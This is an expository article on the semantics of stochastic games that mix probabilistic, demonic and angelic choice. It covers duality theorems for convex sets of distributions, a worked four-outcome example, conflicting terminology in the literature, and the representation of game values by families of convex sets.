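# Combining angelic and demonic nondeterminism with probability in stochastic games

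## Background: chance, helpful choice and hostile choice

Computer scientists who prove things about programs and game theorists who study games played over many rounds often use models that mix chance with choice. A chance step, like the roll of a die, has known probabilities, but the model doesn't specify how often each option of a choice gets picked. To get a definite answer, the analyst assumes that each choice is either *demonic*, made against the stated goal, or *angelic*, made in its favour. When a model contains both kinds of choice alongside chance, its meaning is an expected value, calculated by taking the average at each chance step, the worst case at each demonic choice and the best case at each angelic choice, nested in the order of the steps. Game theorists call this number the value of a stochastic game.

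The terms "angelic" and "demonic" do not imply that a mind makes the choice. A demonic choice can represent an opponent, a manufacturing tolerance, or a detail that a designer has left open.

### States, distributions and expectations

A *state* is a full description of the system at one moment, such as the contents of a program's variables. A *distribution* gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. In this field, an *expectation* is a function that gives each state a number, usually between 0 and 1. Probabilists call this a random variable and keep "expectation" for its average. Morgan, in *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs*, describes the number as what the state is "worth". The *expected value* of an expectation f under a distribution p is the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × f(s).

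Probabilities are a special case of expected values. If every state that meets the goal has the value 1 and every other state has the value 0, the expected value is the probability of meeting the goal.

A nondeterministic choice has no probabilities, not even unknown ones that one might guess at. The chapter *Probabilistic Computations* uses two bets to show why this matters. In the first, a gambler wagers an ounce of gold that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row. Anyone who takes the other side wins with probability 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9%, and should probably accept. In the second, the gambler wagers that a blindfolded oracle will call ten coin flips correctly. The oracle may be guessing, biased or secretly informed, and the set-up gives no way to tell which, so one can say only that losing is possible. A cautious bettor plans for the worst outcome, which is also how one reasons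 about demonic choice.

### One step backwards

Suppose the worth of every possible next state is already known; write v(t) for the worth of state t. The worth of the current state then depends on what kind of step comes next. For a goal measured as a payoff to be made large:

- at a chance step, it is the average of the v(t), weighted by the probabilities;
- at a demonic choice, it is the minimum of the v(t) on offer;
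- at an angelic choice, it is the maximum.

McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, illustrate the first two rules with a board game. Each square holds some face-down cards, and each card lists possible next squares. The player picks a card blind, turns it over, and rolls a die to choose among the squares on it. Some squares hold money, which the player keeps if the game ends there. In their example, one starting square holds a card that wins every time, yet the guaranteed chance of winning from that square is only 1/2, because the player may never pick that card.

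The same book illustrates the arithmetic with a small program that sets x to either −y or +y, with the goal that x ends up at least 0. A demon chooses between a version that sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and one that does so with probability 3/4. If y is negative, the goal requires x to become −y, so the versions succeed with probability 1/3 and 3/4, and the demon picks the first. If y is positive, the goal requires +y, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/4, and the demon picks the second. If y is 0, both versions always succeed. An angel making the same choice would achieve probabilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 1 in these three cases.

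The demon can represent ordinary uncertainty about a product. Suppose the program describes a mass-produced device whose bias lies somewhere between 1/3 and 3/4. A customer who buys one can rely only on the probabilities guaranteed under demonic choice.

Longer runs need no new idea. One starts from the payoffs at the end and works towards the beginning, and the worths computed for one step serve as payoffs for the step before it. This is why the theory needs expectations with values other than 0 and 1, even when the goal is a plain yes or no. Take two fair coins and the goal that they match. After the first flip the goal is still undecided, and both states, heads and tails, have worth 1/2. (Loops have no last step to start from, and there the worth is a fixed point, a solution of a recursive equation.)

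### The names follow the goal

In the rules above, the angel maximises only because the payoff is something good. If the number attached to each state measures harm, the angel minimises and the demon maximises.

The literature uses "angelic" and "demonic" inconsistently. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) resolves angelic choices to maximise the expected value, in contrast to "the more common demonic variant". This causes no trouble when large values are good. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on rewards in probabilistic programs, uses "demonic" for minimising and "angelic" for maximising, whatever the reward measures. It also notes that its angelic calculus resembles an earlier one for expected running time, if rewards are read as time spent. Under that reading, angelic choice makes the expected running time as long as possible, which is hostile to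 anyone who wants the program to finish quickly. Readers of these papers should first check what the value measures and whether larger values are better.

*Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) defines both the angelic and demonic versions and notes that they coincide for a program that has chance but no open choices.

### Games, strategies and value

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model with chance and one chooser. In each state the chooser picks an action, which determines a distribution over next states. A *stochastic game* has two choosers, Max and Min, who try to maximize and minimize the payoff, respectively. In a *turn-based* game, each state with a choice belongs to one player, and only that player moves there. In a concurrent game, both players move at once. An MDP is a turn-based game in which one player owns every state with a choice. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability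 in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* defines MDPs this way, with Max as the owner.

A *strategy* specifies what a player does after each possible history of play, which may be to randomize between actions. A strategy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state. Once both players have fixed their strategies, only chance remains, and the payoff has an ordinary expected value.

Suppose Max chooses a strategy first and Min replies knowing it. Max can then guarantee the maximum over Max's strategies of the minimum over Min's. If Min chooses first instead, Min can hold Max to the minimum over Min's strategies of the maximum over Max's. If the two numbers are equal, that number is the *value* of the game. Equality has to be proved, because the player who chooses first could in principle do worse. According to lecture slides from PRISM, a software tool for checking probabilistic systems,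 the two numbers are equal in games where Max tries to reach a goal and Min tries to prevent it. According to the same slides, both players can play optimally without memory or randomisation in the turn-based version.

*Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) turns each program into a stochastic game between players called angel and demon. Each position consists of a point in the program and the values of its variables. A player's strategy, which the paper calls a scheduler, picks the next transition after every finite run that ends at one of that player's positions.

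### Where the ideas come from

The work on games is older. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. His players choose at the same moment in each round. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, he assumed finitely many states and moves, and some chance of play ending at every step, whatever the players do. Under those conditions he proved that the game has a value and that each player has an optimal strategy that is stationary, meaning that it does not depend on the history. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped the requirement that play ends, and noted that the game reduces to an MDP when one player is a dummy. Turn-based games became an established subject in the 1980s and 1990s.

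Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, allowed a program to leave a choice open. His program for the larger of x and y may copy x if x ≥ y and may copy y if y ≥ x, so either line may run when the two are equal. His rule for correctness requires every line that could run to lead to an acceptable result, which is the minimum rule restricted to 0 and 1. Dijkstra wrote that he had to overcome "a considerable mental resistance" before taking such programs seriously. The paper does not use the word "demonic". Ribeiro, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Tour Through the Programming Choices*, trace the word to a November 1974 manuscript in which Dijkstra imagined a "daemon" that decides arbitrarily.

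Helpful choice has a separate history. Ribeiro and colleagues trace it to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on search programs, where a program can "choose" a move in the eight-queens puzzle and the choice is assumed to be one that leads to a solution. They credit Broy and Wirsing, in 1981, with what seems to be the first use of the word "angelic", though in a different sense from today's. Ralph Back and Joakim von Wright then put both kinds of choice into one algebra. They ordered programs by what each can guarantee. In that order, the demonic choice between two programs is their greatest lower bound, and the angelic choice is their least upper bound.

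In the early 1980s Dexter Kozen replaced true-or-false conditions with real-valued functions of the state, so that a correctness statement became a claim about averages over many runs. He also replaced Dijkstra's open choice with a probabilistic one. McIver and Morgan regard losing open choice as a drawback, because it lets a specification leave room for different implementations. Even "flip a nearly fair coin" needs an open choice, because a coin that lands heads with probability 0.49 and one that does so with probability 0.51 are both acceptable. In the 1990s He Jifeng's group and Morgan's group restored demonic choice alongside probabilistic choice, with the minimum as its rule. In 2001 McIver and Morgan published a treatment that also included angelic choice, and a chapter of their book covers it.

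### A game with four outcomes

A very small game is enough to show all of this at work. There are four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The agent moves first and picks either the pair {a, b} or the pair {c, d}. The environment then picks one outcome from that pair. The agent wants a high payoff and the analyst assumes that the environment wants a low one. If f gives the payoff of each outcome, the value is

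G(f) = max( min(f(a), f(b)), min(f(c), f(d)) ).

If f(a) = 1, f(b) = 0.4, f(c) = 0.5 and f(d) = 0.6, then {a, b} guarantees 0.4 and {c, d} guarantees 0.5. The agent therefore picks {c, d}, which gives G(f) = 0.5 but rules out a, the best outcome.

The value is still 0.5 if the environment commits to a strategy first. The environment has four strategies, one for each combination of replies to the two pairs. If it commits to b after the first pair and c after the second, the agent can get only 0.4 or 0.5. Choosing between the pairs at random does not help the agent, since a mixture of 0.4 and 0.5 never exceeds 0.5.

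For a second payoff, suppose the goal is to end in a or c, so g(a) = g(c) = 1 and g(b) = g(d) = 0. Each pair contains a losing outcome, so G(g) = max(0, 0) = 0. The agent cannot guarantee any chance of success, although half of the outcomes are wins.

Different assumptions about who makes the two choices give different numbers from the same payoffs:

| Who picks the pair | Who picks the outcome | Result for f | Result for g |
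|---|---|---|---|
| angel | angel | 1 | 1 |
| angel | fair coin | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| angel | demon | 0.5 | 0 |
| demon | angel | 0.6 | 1 |
| demon | demon | 0.4 | 0 |

The second and third rows show that the assumption about the environment changes the best action as well as the predicted payoff. If a fair coin picks the outcome, {a, b} is worth 0.7 to the agent under f and {c, d} only 0.55, so the agent should pick {a, b}. Against a hostile environment, it should pick {c, d}.

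The game also shows the error that comes from keeping the names "angelic" and "demonic" attached to max and min when the payoff measures harm. Let h = 1 − f measure harm, so that a, b, c and d carry harm 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If the agent minimises harm and the environment maximises it, the result is min(max(0, 0.6), max(0.5, 0.4)) = 0.5, which equals 1 − G(f), as it should. Applying the original formula to h instead gives G(h) = max(0, 0.4) = 0.4. This is the value of a different game, in which the agent tries to do harm and the environment tries to limit it. It is not a valid guarantee for the first game, because the agent there cannot keep harm below 0.5.

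With chance added, a fair coin decides whether the game is played, and the agent receives a fixed payoff of 0.3 if it is not. The game is worth 0.5 under f, so the overall value is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.4. Under g the game is worth 0, so the overall value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.15. If both sides of the coin led to games, the overall value would still be the average of the two games' values, because the players see how the coin lands before they choose. Within one game, however, the value of the sum of two payoffs can differ from the sum of their values. Here G(f + g) is 0.6, but G(f) + G(g) is 0.5.

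## Why one convex set of distributions no longer suffices

In the four-outcome game, the value of the sum of two payoffs was larger than the sum of their values. Chance alone cannot produce this gap, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but open choices can. If all the open choices belong to one side, the gap always has the same sign, which is enough regularity for a single convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members) to describe the whole model. When both sides have choices, the gap can have either sign, and no single set can describe the model.

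### Choices on one side

McIver and Morgan recall the classical result for chance alone. Let F be a rule that assigns a number F(f) to each payoff f on a finite set of outcomes. If F is linear, never negative on non-negative payoffs, and gives the value 1 to the constant payoff 1, then F is the expected value under exactly one distribution.

Now let a demon pick the distribution from a set C, so that F(f) is the smallest expected value of f over C. F is usually no longer linear, but it has four properties:

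- it is monotone: if f ≤ g at every outcome, then F(f) ≤ F(g);
- it is constant-additive: F(f + c) = F(f) + c for every constant c;
- it is positively homogeneous: F(kf) = kF(f) for every k ≥ 0;
- it is superadditive: F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g).

Superadditivity holds because the demon must choose a single distribution for both payoffs. Whichever distribution is worst for f + g gives f an expected value of at least F(f) and g one of at least F(g). A rule that is positively homogeneous and superadditive is *superlinear*.

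The duality theorem is the converse. Every F that is monotone, constant-additive and superlinear is the minimum expected value over exactly one closed, convex, non-empty set of distributions, namely

C = { p : for every payoff f, the expected value of f under p is at least F(f) }.

In other words, C contains just those distributions under which all of F's lower bounds hold.

For each payoff f, we need a distribution in C whose expected value for f is exactly F(f). Because F is superlinear, the region under its graph is a convex cone, so some plane through the origin touches the graph at f and lies on or above it everywhere. That plane is the graph of a linear rule Λ with Λ(f) = F(f) and Λ(h) ≥ F(h) for every h. Λ is never negative on non-negative payoffs, because h ≥ 0 gives Λ(h) ≥ F(h) ≥ F(0) = 0. Also, Λ(1) = 1, because Λ(1) ≥ F(1) = 1 and Λ(−1) ≥ F(−1) = −1. By the classical result, Λ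 is the expected value under a distribution. Uniqueness also follows from a plane argument. If a distribution p lies outside a closed convex set D, some plane separates p from D, and its coefficients form a payoff whose expected value under p is lower than its minimum expected value over D. Two different closed convex sets therefore have different minimum expected values for some payoff.

Without convexity, C would not be unique. A demon limited to the biases 1/3 and 3/4 achieves the same minimum expected value as one who can also use every bias in between, because the expected value under a mixture is never below the lower of the two biases' expected values.

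A corresponding theorem holds for maxima. If F is monotone, constant-additive and *sublinear* (positively homogeneous, with F(f + g) ≤ F(f) + F(g)), then F(f) is the maximum expected value of f over a unique closed convex set of distributions. This follows from applying the first theorem to the functional f ↦ −F(−f).

The same set C yields both bounds. The largest expected value of f is minus the smallest expected value of −f, so

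upper(f) = −lower(−f).

Suppose that the environment alone picks among the outcomes a, b, c and d, and the analyst knows only that a has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Let the payoffs at a, b, c and d be 1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The worst distribution gives a probability 0.2 and b the rest, for an expected payoff of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The best gives a probability 0.5 and d the rest, for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. It is common to use both the minimum and the maximum over such a set. Goubault-Larrecq (2024) describes the largest probability of an event over the set as the probability that it may happen, and the smallest as the probability that it must.

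The theorem extends beyond finite sets. *Just Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) treats non-negative payoffs on a topological space and calls rules like F *previsions*, a notion that goes back to Peter Walley. The minimum version holds on every space, and the maximum version holds under a technical condition that every locally compact space meets. *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* (Keimel and Plotkin, 2017) proves similar representation theorems for convex sets of distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than 1.

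Programs need that last relaxation because they may run forever, and the missing probability then stands for runs that earn nothing. Morgan, McIver and Seidel, in *Probabilistic Predicate Transformers*, worked out such conditions for programs with demonic choice. Ying (2003), in *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic*, restates their result with the same formula for C and one extra requirement: a set that contains a distribution must also contain every distribution that gives each state at least as much probability. Adding these distributions does not change the minimum expected value of any non-negative payoff, because none of them gives a lower expected value than the original distribution.

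### A clash of words

McIver and Morgan call the demonic condition "sublinearity", but it is the same inequality that makes a minimum of averages superlinear in convex analysis. It requires the value of a combined payoff to be at least the combination of the values, which is superadditivity as defined above. In a footnote in their book, McIver and Morgan call the opposite inequality "super-linearity". Ying follows them and calls F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g) "sub-additivity".

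Goubault-Larrecq's *On the Preservation of Projective Limits by Functors* (2024) uses the convex-analysis terms "sublinear" and "superlinear" for previsions. It labels the sublinear ones AP (angelic and probabilistic) and the superlinear ones DP (demonic and probabilistic).

| Inequality | Open choice it describes | Convex analysis, Goubault-Larrecq | McIver and Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g) | demonic (a minimum) | superlinear | sublinear |
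| F(f + g) ≤ F(f) + F(g) | angelic (a maximum) | sublinear | super-linear |

Readers who move between these literatures should go by the direction of the inequality rather than the prefix. The terms below follow the usage of convex analysis.

### Two sums that break the duality

Recall the value of the four-outcome game, where the agent picks a pair and the environment an outcome from it:

G(f) = max( min(f(a), f(b)), min(f(c), f(d)) ).

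Take the goal "end in a", with payoff (1, 0, 0, 0). The environment can always avoid a, so the value is 0. The goal "end in b" also has value 0, for the same reason. But the sum of the two payoffs is (1, 1, 0, 0), the goal "end in a or b", and the agent achieves that with certainty by picking {a, b}. So

G(1, 0, 0, 0) + G(0, 1, 0, 0) = 0, while G(1, 1, 0, 0) = 1.

The environment can avoid either outcome but not both, and G is therefore not subadditive.

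Next take the goals "end in a or b" and "end in c or d". The agent can guarantee either one, so each has value 1. Their sum is the constant payoff (1, 1, 1, 1), which is worth 1. So

G(1, 1, 0, 0) + G(0, 0, 1, 1) = 2, while G(1, 1, 1, 1) = 1.

This time it is the agent who can have either but not both, and G is not superadditive.

It follows that no set of distributions, convex or not, gives G as a minimum or as a maximum. We can also check this without the theorem. Suppose G were the minimum over a set C. Since G(1, 1, 0, 0) = 1, every distribution in C would have to put all its probability on {a, b}. Since G(0, 0, 1, 1) = 1, every distribution in C would also have to put all its probability on {c, d}. No distribution does both, so C would be empty. Now suppose G were the maximum over C. Since "end in a" and "end in b" both have value 0, every distribution in C would give a and b probability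 0. Then "end in a or b" would also have value 0, but its value is 1.

Neither example involves probability, so the failure comes from mixing two kinds of choice, not from mixing choice with probability. McIver and Morgan present their "sublinearity" as the numerical version of conjunctivity, an older law for programs without probability. Under this law, a program that guarantees A and also guarantees B must guarantee "A and B". The agent in the four-outcome game can guarantee "a or b" and can guarantee "c or d", but nobody can guarantee both at once. Conjunctivity therefore fails for programs with angelic choice even without probability.

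McIver and Morgan (2001), in *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs*, arrange programs into nested classes: deterministic programs (which may still make probabilistic choices), programs with demonic choice, and programs with both demonic and angelic choice. Each class has its own characteristic conditions. Linearity fails when demonic choice is added, and superadditivity also fails when angelic choice is added to demonic choice.

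### Exchanging the players

With one set, the formula −F(−f) turns a lower bound into an upper bound. It is tempting to apply it to G and treat G(f) and −G(−f) as the two ends of an interval. Since −min(−x, −y) = max(x, y), the result is

−G(−f) = min( max(f(a), f(b)), max(f(c), f(d)) ).

The *conjugate* of G, −G(−f), is the value of a different game, in which the environment picks the pair and the agent picks the outcome. The inner minus sign reverses what each chooser wants, and the outer one restores the scale. Chance steps are unchanged because minus the average of −f is the average of f. *De Groot Duality and Models of Choice* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2009) shows the same pattern in a more abstract setting, where a duality swaps angelic and demonic choice and leaves probabilistic choice unchanged.

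For 0/1 payoffs, max is "or" and min is "and", so G is "(a and b) or (c and d)" and its conjugate, which exchanges the two operations, is "(a or b) and (c or d)". *Ambitropical geometry, hyperconvexity and zero-sum games* (2021) proves more generally that finitely generated, positively homogeneous Shapley operators, such as G, correspond exactly to monotone Boolean functions.

The conjugate also explains why the original formula gave the wrong value, 0.4, when applied earlier to the harm h = 1 − f. By constant-additivity, G(1 − f) = 1 + G(−f), which is 1 minus the conjugate of G at f. The conjugate is the value of the game with the players exchanged, here 0.6, so the formula returned 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

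Neither G nor its conjugate is always the larger:

| Goal | Payoff | G | Conjugate of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| end in a or b | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| end in a or c | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Read as an interval, the first row would run from 1 down to 0. This can't happen for a superlinear F, because superadditivity gives F(f) + F(−f) ≤ F(0) = 0, and so F(f) ≤ −F(−f). G is not superadditive, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

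*Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) uses pairs of previsions, called *forks*, to model what it calls erratic choice, which is neither helpful nor hostile. A fork records the lower and upper bounds for this choice, and the two form an interval. The paper labels the space of forks ADP, for angelic, demonic and probabilistic, which can mislead because it looks like a description of a game. G and its conjugate can't be the two halves of a fork, because they concern two different opponents.

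### What survives

G keeps three of the four properties. It is monotone, positively homogeneous and constant-additive, because a maximum, a minimum and a weighted average each have these properties and nesting preserves them. The same is true of every finite game, however its chance steps and choices alternate.

Two of them are enough to bound the effect of errors in the payoffs. Let ε be the largest difference between f and g at any outcome. Then f ≤ g + ε everywhere. By monotonicity, G(f) ≤ G(g + ε), and by constant-additivity the right-hand side equals G(g) + ε. Exchanging f and g gives the same bound the other way round, so

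|G(f) − G(g)| ≤ ε.

This property is *1-Lipschitz continuity*, or nonexpansiveness, in the maximum norm. If every payoff is accurate to within 0.05, then so is the value. However, a small change in the payoffs can switch the agent's best choice from one pair to the other.

The argument proves slightly more than the symmetric bound. G(f) exceeds G(g) by at most the largest amount by which f exceeds g anywhere, no matter how far f falls below g elsewhere. *A maximin characterization of the escape rate of nonexpansive mappings* (2010) uses this one-sided bound for Shapley operators. If a verifier overestimates some payoffs by up to 0.02 and underestimates others by up to 0.3, the computed value is at most 0.02 too high.

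*Minimax representation of nonexpansive functions and application to zero-sum recursive games* (2016) characterises Shapley operators by the two properties used in this proof, monotonicity and constant-additivity (which it calls "additive homogeneity"), and treats the positively homogeneous operators as a subclass. Positive homogeneity fails more easily than the other two properties. If the agent also collects a fixed 0.1 on the way, the value becomes 0.1 + G(f), so doubling f no longer doubles the value, but the error bound is unaffected.

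Constant-additivity holds only in a weaker form when a program might not terminate. If a tenth of all runs never terminate, adding a constant c to every final payoff adds only 0.9c to the value. The error bound holds in this case too, because its proof needs only that adding c ≥ 0 to the payoffs never adds more than c to the value. McIver and Morgan include a condition of this kind in their definition by subtracting a constant. *Just Previsions* calls it "subnormalized".

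*Theory Transformers*, part of a computer-checked development of McIver and Morgan's logic, similarly defines a healthy program as one that satisfies monotonicity, scaling (positive homogeneity) and *feasibility*, which means that the value never exceeds the largest payoff. A proof that uses only these three properties also holds for games, but any step that adds two guarantees together needs rechecking.

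### What a verifier loses

A single set C is convenient to compute with. If finitely many linear inequalities describe C, finding lower(f) is a linear programming problem, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The solution also comes with a certificate, a proof of the bound that anyone can check by hand. In the example where a has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the payoff (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) is 0.4 + 0.6 at a and at least 0.4 everywhere else. Its expected value is therefore at least 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is the exact lower bound. The same inequalities also determine the lower and upper bounds for every other payoff.

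If two payoffs each have value at least t under a superlinear F, so does any mixture of them. This fails for the game's G, where (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) each have value 1 but their equal mixture, which is ½ everywhere, has value ½. The payoffs that meet a given target therefore need not form a convex set, so a single linear program over one set of distributions cannot represent the game. An upper bound for the exchanged game requires a separate calculation and addresses a different question.

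Once the agent commits to a strategy, only the environment's choices remain and the duality theorem applies again. If the agent commits to {c, d}, the guarantee is min(f(c), f(d)), and the set consists of all distributions on c and d. For one fixed payoff, we can therefore find an optimal strategy for the agent, fix it, and use the resulting set to prove a lower bound on the value. Other payoffs may need a different strategy, since the agent should choose {a, b} for (1, 1, 0, 0) but {c, d} for (0, 0, 1, 1). Working backwards through a longer run requires the value for many payoffs. A description that covers every payoff keeps one set for each of the agent's strategies and takes a maximum over them, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of choices the agent makes.

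A simpler alternative is to *flatten* the game by collecting every distribution that the two players could produce together. In the four-outcome game, this set contains every distribution over a, b, c and d, so the bounds for any payoff are the payoff's smallest and largest values. Only the lower bound is a valid guarantee, and it is often useless. For example, the lower bound on the probability of ending in a or b is 0, even though the agent can ensure that one of them occurs.

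A more serious problem is that different games can produce the same set. Suppose the agent chooses between {a, b} and {c, d}, and the environment then picks an outcome from the chosen pair. The agent can guarantee ending in a or b, so that objective has value 1. If the pairs are {a, c} and {b, d} instead, the reachable distributions are the same, but the value is 0 because each pair contains a losing outcome. The set also stays the same if the agent makes both choices, or if the environment does. It records which distributions are possible, but not which player can steer towards them.

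Flattening also breaks refinement, the step in program development from a loose specification to a more definite program. With demonic choice alone, McIver and Morgan treat refinement as shrinking the set of possible behaviours. A smaller set cannot lower the minimum, so every guarantee proved for the specification holds for the program. With two players, the value can rise or fall when the set grows. For example, the game with payoffs (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) has value 0.5. Adding a fifth outcome e enlarges the flattened set in the same way whichever player can choose it. If e has payoff 0.9 and the agent may pick it outright, the value rises to 0.9. If e has payoff 0.1 and the environment may answer either pair with it, the value falls to 0.1.

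Some analyses need only one set because they leave one side's choices open and assume that the other side chooses at random. Two models of the Monty Hall puzzle do this in different ways. In the puzzle, a prize sits behind one of three curtains, the contestant picks a curtain, the host opens another that hides nothing, and the contestant may then switch. In McIver and Morgan's program, a demon hides the prize and decides which curtain the host opens, and the contestant's first pick is random. The guaranteed chance of winning is 2/3 with switching and 1/3 without. In *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, the prize is placed at random and the contestant's decisions are left open. The best achievable chance is again 2/3, by switching. The first 2/3 is a guarantee that holds however the prize is hidden, provided the contestant's first pick is random, while the second is the most a contestant can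 achieve when the prize is placed at random.

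## Families of sets: the representation that replaces the convex set

One convex set of distributions for each of the agent's strategies is enough to describe a finite turn-based game. The game's value is the maximum over these sets of the minimum expected payoff in each. Conversely, any rule for valuing payoffs that is monotone, positively homogeneous and constant-additive comes from a family of such sets, even if the rule was not defined from a game.

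### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and write p·f for the expected value of the payoff f under the distribution p. Let F assign a number to every payoff, where payoffs may be negative. The theorem says that F is monotone, positively homogeneous and constant-additive exactly when some family of non-empty, closed, convex sets of distributions satisfies, for every f,

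F(f) = max over the sets C in the family of ( min over p in C of p·f ).

One direction is the nesting argument already used for G: averages, minima and maxima all preserve the three properties.

For the other direction, build one set for each payoff g:

C_g = { p : p·g ≥ F(g) }.

C_g is the set of distributions under which the expected value of g is at least F(g). A single linear inequality defines it within the set of all distributions, so it is closed and convex. Homogeneity gives F(0) = 0, constant-additivity then gives F(c) = c for every constant c, and monotonicity implies that F(g) is at most the largest payoff in g. The distribution that puts all its probability on g's best outcome therefore belongs to C_g, so C_g is non-empty.

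By definition, the minimum of p·f over C_f is at least F(f). We still have to show that the minimum of p·f over C_g is at most F(f) for every g. It will follow that the maximum over all g equals F(f) and that g = f achieves it.

Finding the minimum over C_g is a linear program: minimise p·f over p, where the probabilities are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy p·g ≥ F(g). Every linear program has a *dual*, a maximisation problem with one variable for each constraint, and the two problems have the same optimum whenever the first has one. Here the dual is to maximise c + λF(g) over numbers c and λ ≥ 0 with c + λg(s) ≤ f(s) at every outcome s. Take an optimal pair c, λ. Since f ≥ c + λg everywhere,

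F(f) ≥ F(c + λg) = c + λF(g) = min over p in C_g of p·f.

Monotonicity gives the inequality, and the other two properties give the first equality. That completes the proof.

*Minimax representation of nonexpansive functions and application to zero-sum recursive games*, by Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, proves the theorem with the minimum outside and the maximum inside, including for infinitely many outcomes. Applying their version to f ↦ −F(−f) produces the sets C_g. They also reduce the family to the payoffs with F(g) = 0, which are enough because adding a constant to g leaves C_g unchanged. Every corner of C_g puts its probability on at most two outcomes, because it is either a single outcome or a point where the boundary p·g = F(g) cuts an edge between two outcomes. Any F with the three properties is therefore the value of a one-round game in which Max chooses a payoff g with F(g) = 0 and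 Min responds with an outcome or a lottery between two.

### Testing it on the four-outcome game

For the payoff f = (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6), the game has value G(f) = 0.5. The set C_f contains the distributions with

p(a) + 0.4p(b) + 0.5p(c) + 0.6p(d) ≥ 0.5.

Its corners are a, c, d, the mixture of a with probability 1/6 and b with probability 5/6, and the even mixture of b and d.

Now consider a different payoff, f′ = (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.6). Its expected values at the five corners are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45, so its minimum expected value over C_f is 0.4. The dual solution, c = −0.1 and λ = 1, gives the same bound, since f′ never falls below f − 0.1. From G(f) = 0.5 and the three properties of G alone, we can conclude that G(f′) is at least 0.4, but nothing stronger. The actual value is 0.6, which is the minimum over C_f′.

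The construction uses infinitely many sets, but two are enough for this game. Since G(1, 1, 0, 0) = G(0, 0, 1, 1) = 1, the set for (1, 1, 0, 0) contains exactly the distributions on {a, b}, and the set for (0, 0, 1, 1) contains exactly those on {c, d}. Every other C_g contains one of these two. If the agent's best choice for g is {a, b}, for example, then every distribution on {a, b} gives g an expected value of at least G(g). A larger set cannot have a larger minimum, so the two sets still give G when the others are dropped.

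### Testing it on Hurwicz's weighted mix

In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for decisions without known probabilities: weigh the worst case against the best. With a weight α between 0 and 1,

H(f) = α min f + (1 − α) max f.

H involves no opponent and no order of moves, yet it has the three properties. With α = ½ it is neither superadditive nor subadditive, so no single set can represent it. The payoffs (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) are each worth ½, but their sum is also worth ½. The payoffs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1) are each worth ½, but their sum, (2, 1, 1, 1), is worth 1.5.

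A family with one set per outcome represents H. The set for outcome s contains the distributions that give s a probability of at least 1 − α and spread the rest in any way. Its minimum expected value is (1 − α)f(s) + α min f, and maximizing over s gives H(f). For f = (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and α = ½, the four sets give 0.7, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, so H(f) is 0.7. This corresponds to a game in which the agent names an outcome, which occurs with probability 1 − α, and otherwise a hostile environment chooses the outcome.

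### Many families, one canonical family

Different families can represent the same G. In the four-outcome game, let M be the set of all distributions that give {a, b} and {c, d} probability ½ each. The minimum of p·f over M is the average of min(f(a), f(b)) and min(f(c), f(d)), which never exceeds the larger of these two minima. Adding M to the two-set family therefore leaves G unchanged. M is what the agent gets by flipping a fair coin to choose between the pairs, which is allowed but never helps the agent.

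Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, solves this by taking all closed convex sets whose minimum is at most F for every payoff, and shows that they form the largest family that represents F. Because the largest family is unique, it can serve as the canonical one.

For the four-outcome game, a closed convex set D belongs to the family exactly when it meets every line segment that joins a distribution on {a, b} to a distribution on {c, d}. If D meets every such segment, let p and q be the worst distributions for a payoff f on {a, b} and {c, d}. Some point of the segment from p to q lies in D, and its expected value is at most the larger of p·f and q·f, which is G(f). If D misses the segment from some p to some q, a plane separates D from that segment, and its coefficients form a payoff f whose minimum over D is greater than both p·f and q·f, hence greater than G(f).

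The same test works for any finite number of sets. D passes if it meets the convex hull (the set of all mixtures) of every selection of one distribution from each set. Canonical families can therefore be described without mentioning F. A family is canonical if it is non-empty, closed under limits, and contains every D that passes the test for some finite group of its members. For finitely many outcomes, the proof that such a family contains every D whose minimum never exceeds F extends the separation argument. If a slightly enlarged copy of D fails the test for every finite group of members, a compactness argument gives one distribution from each member such that a plane separates them all from D. The plane's coefficients form a payoff on which D's minimum exceeds F. So if D's minimum never exceeds F, the family contains slightly enlarged copies of D, and closure under limits adds D itself.

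In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose beliefs are convex sets of distributions, functionals with the three properties are called *ambidistributions*. They measure an agent's power over a system, meaning which parts the agent controls, which follow known probabilities and which are unpredictable. Each ambidistribution corresponds to exactly one canonical family, just as each lower expectation corresponds to exactly one closed convex set (a result that *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) credits to Huber).

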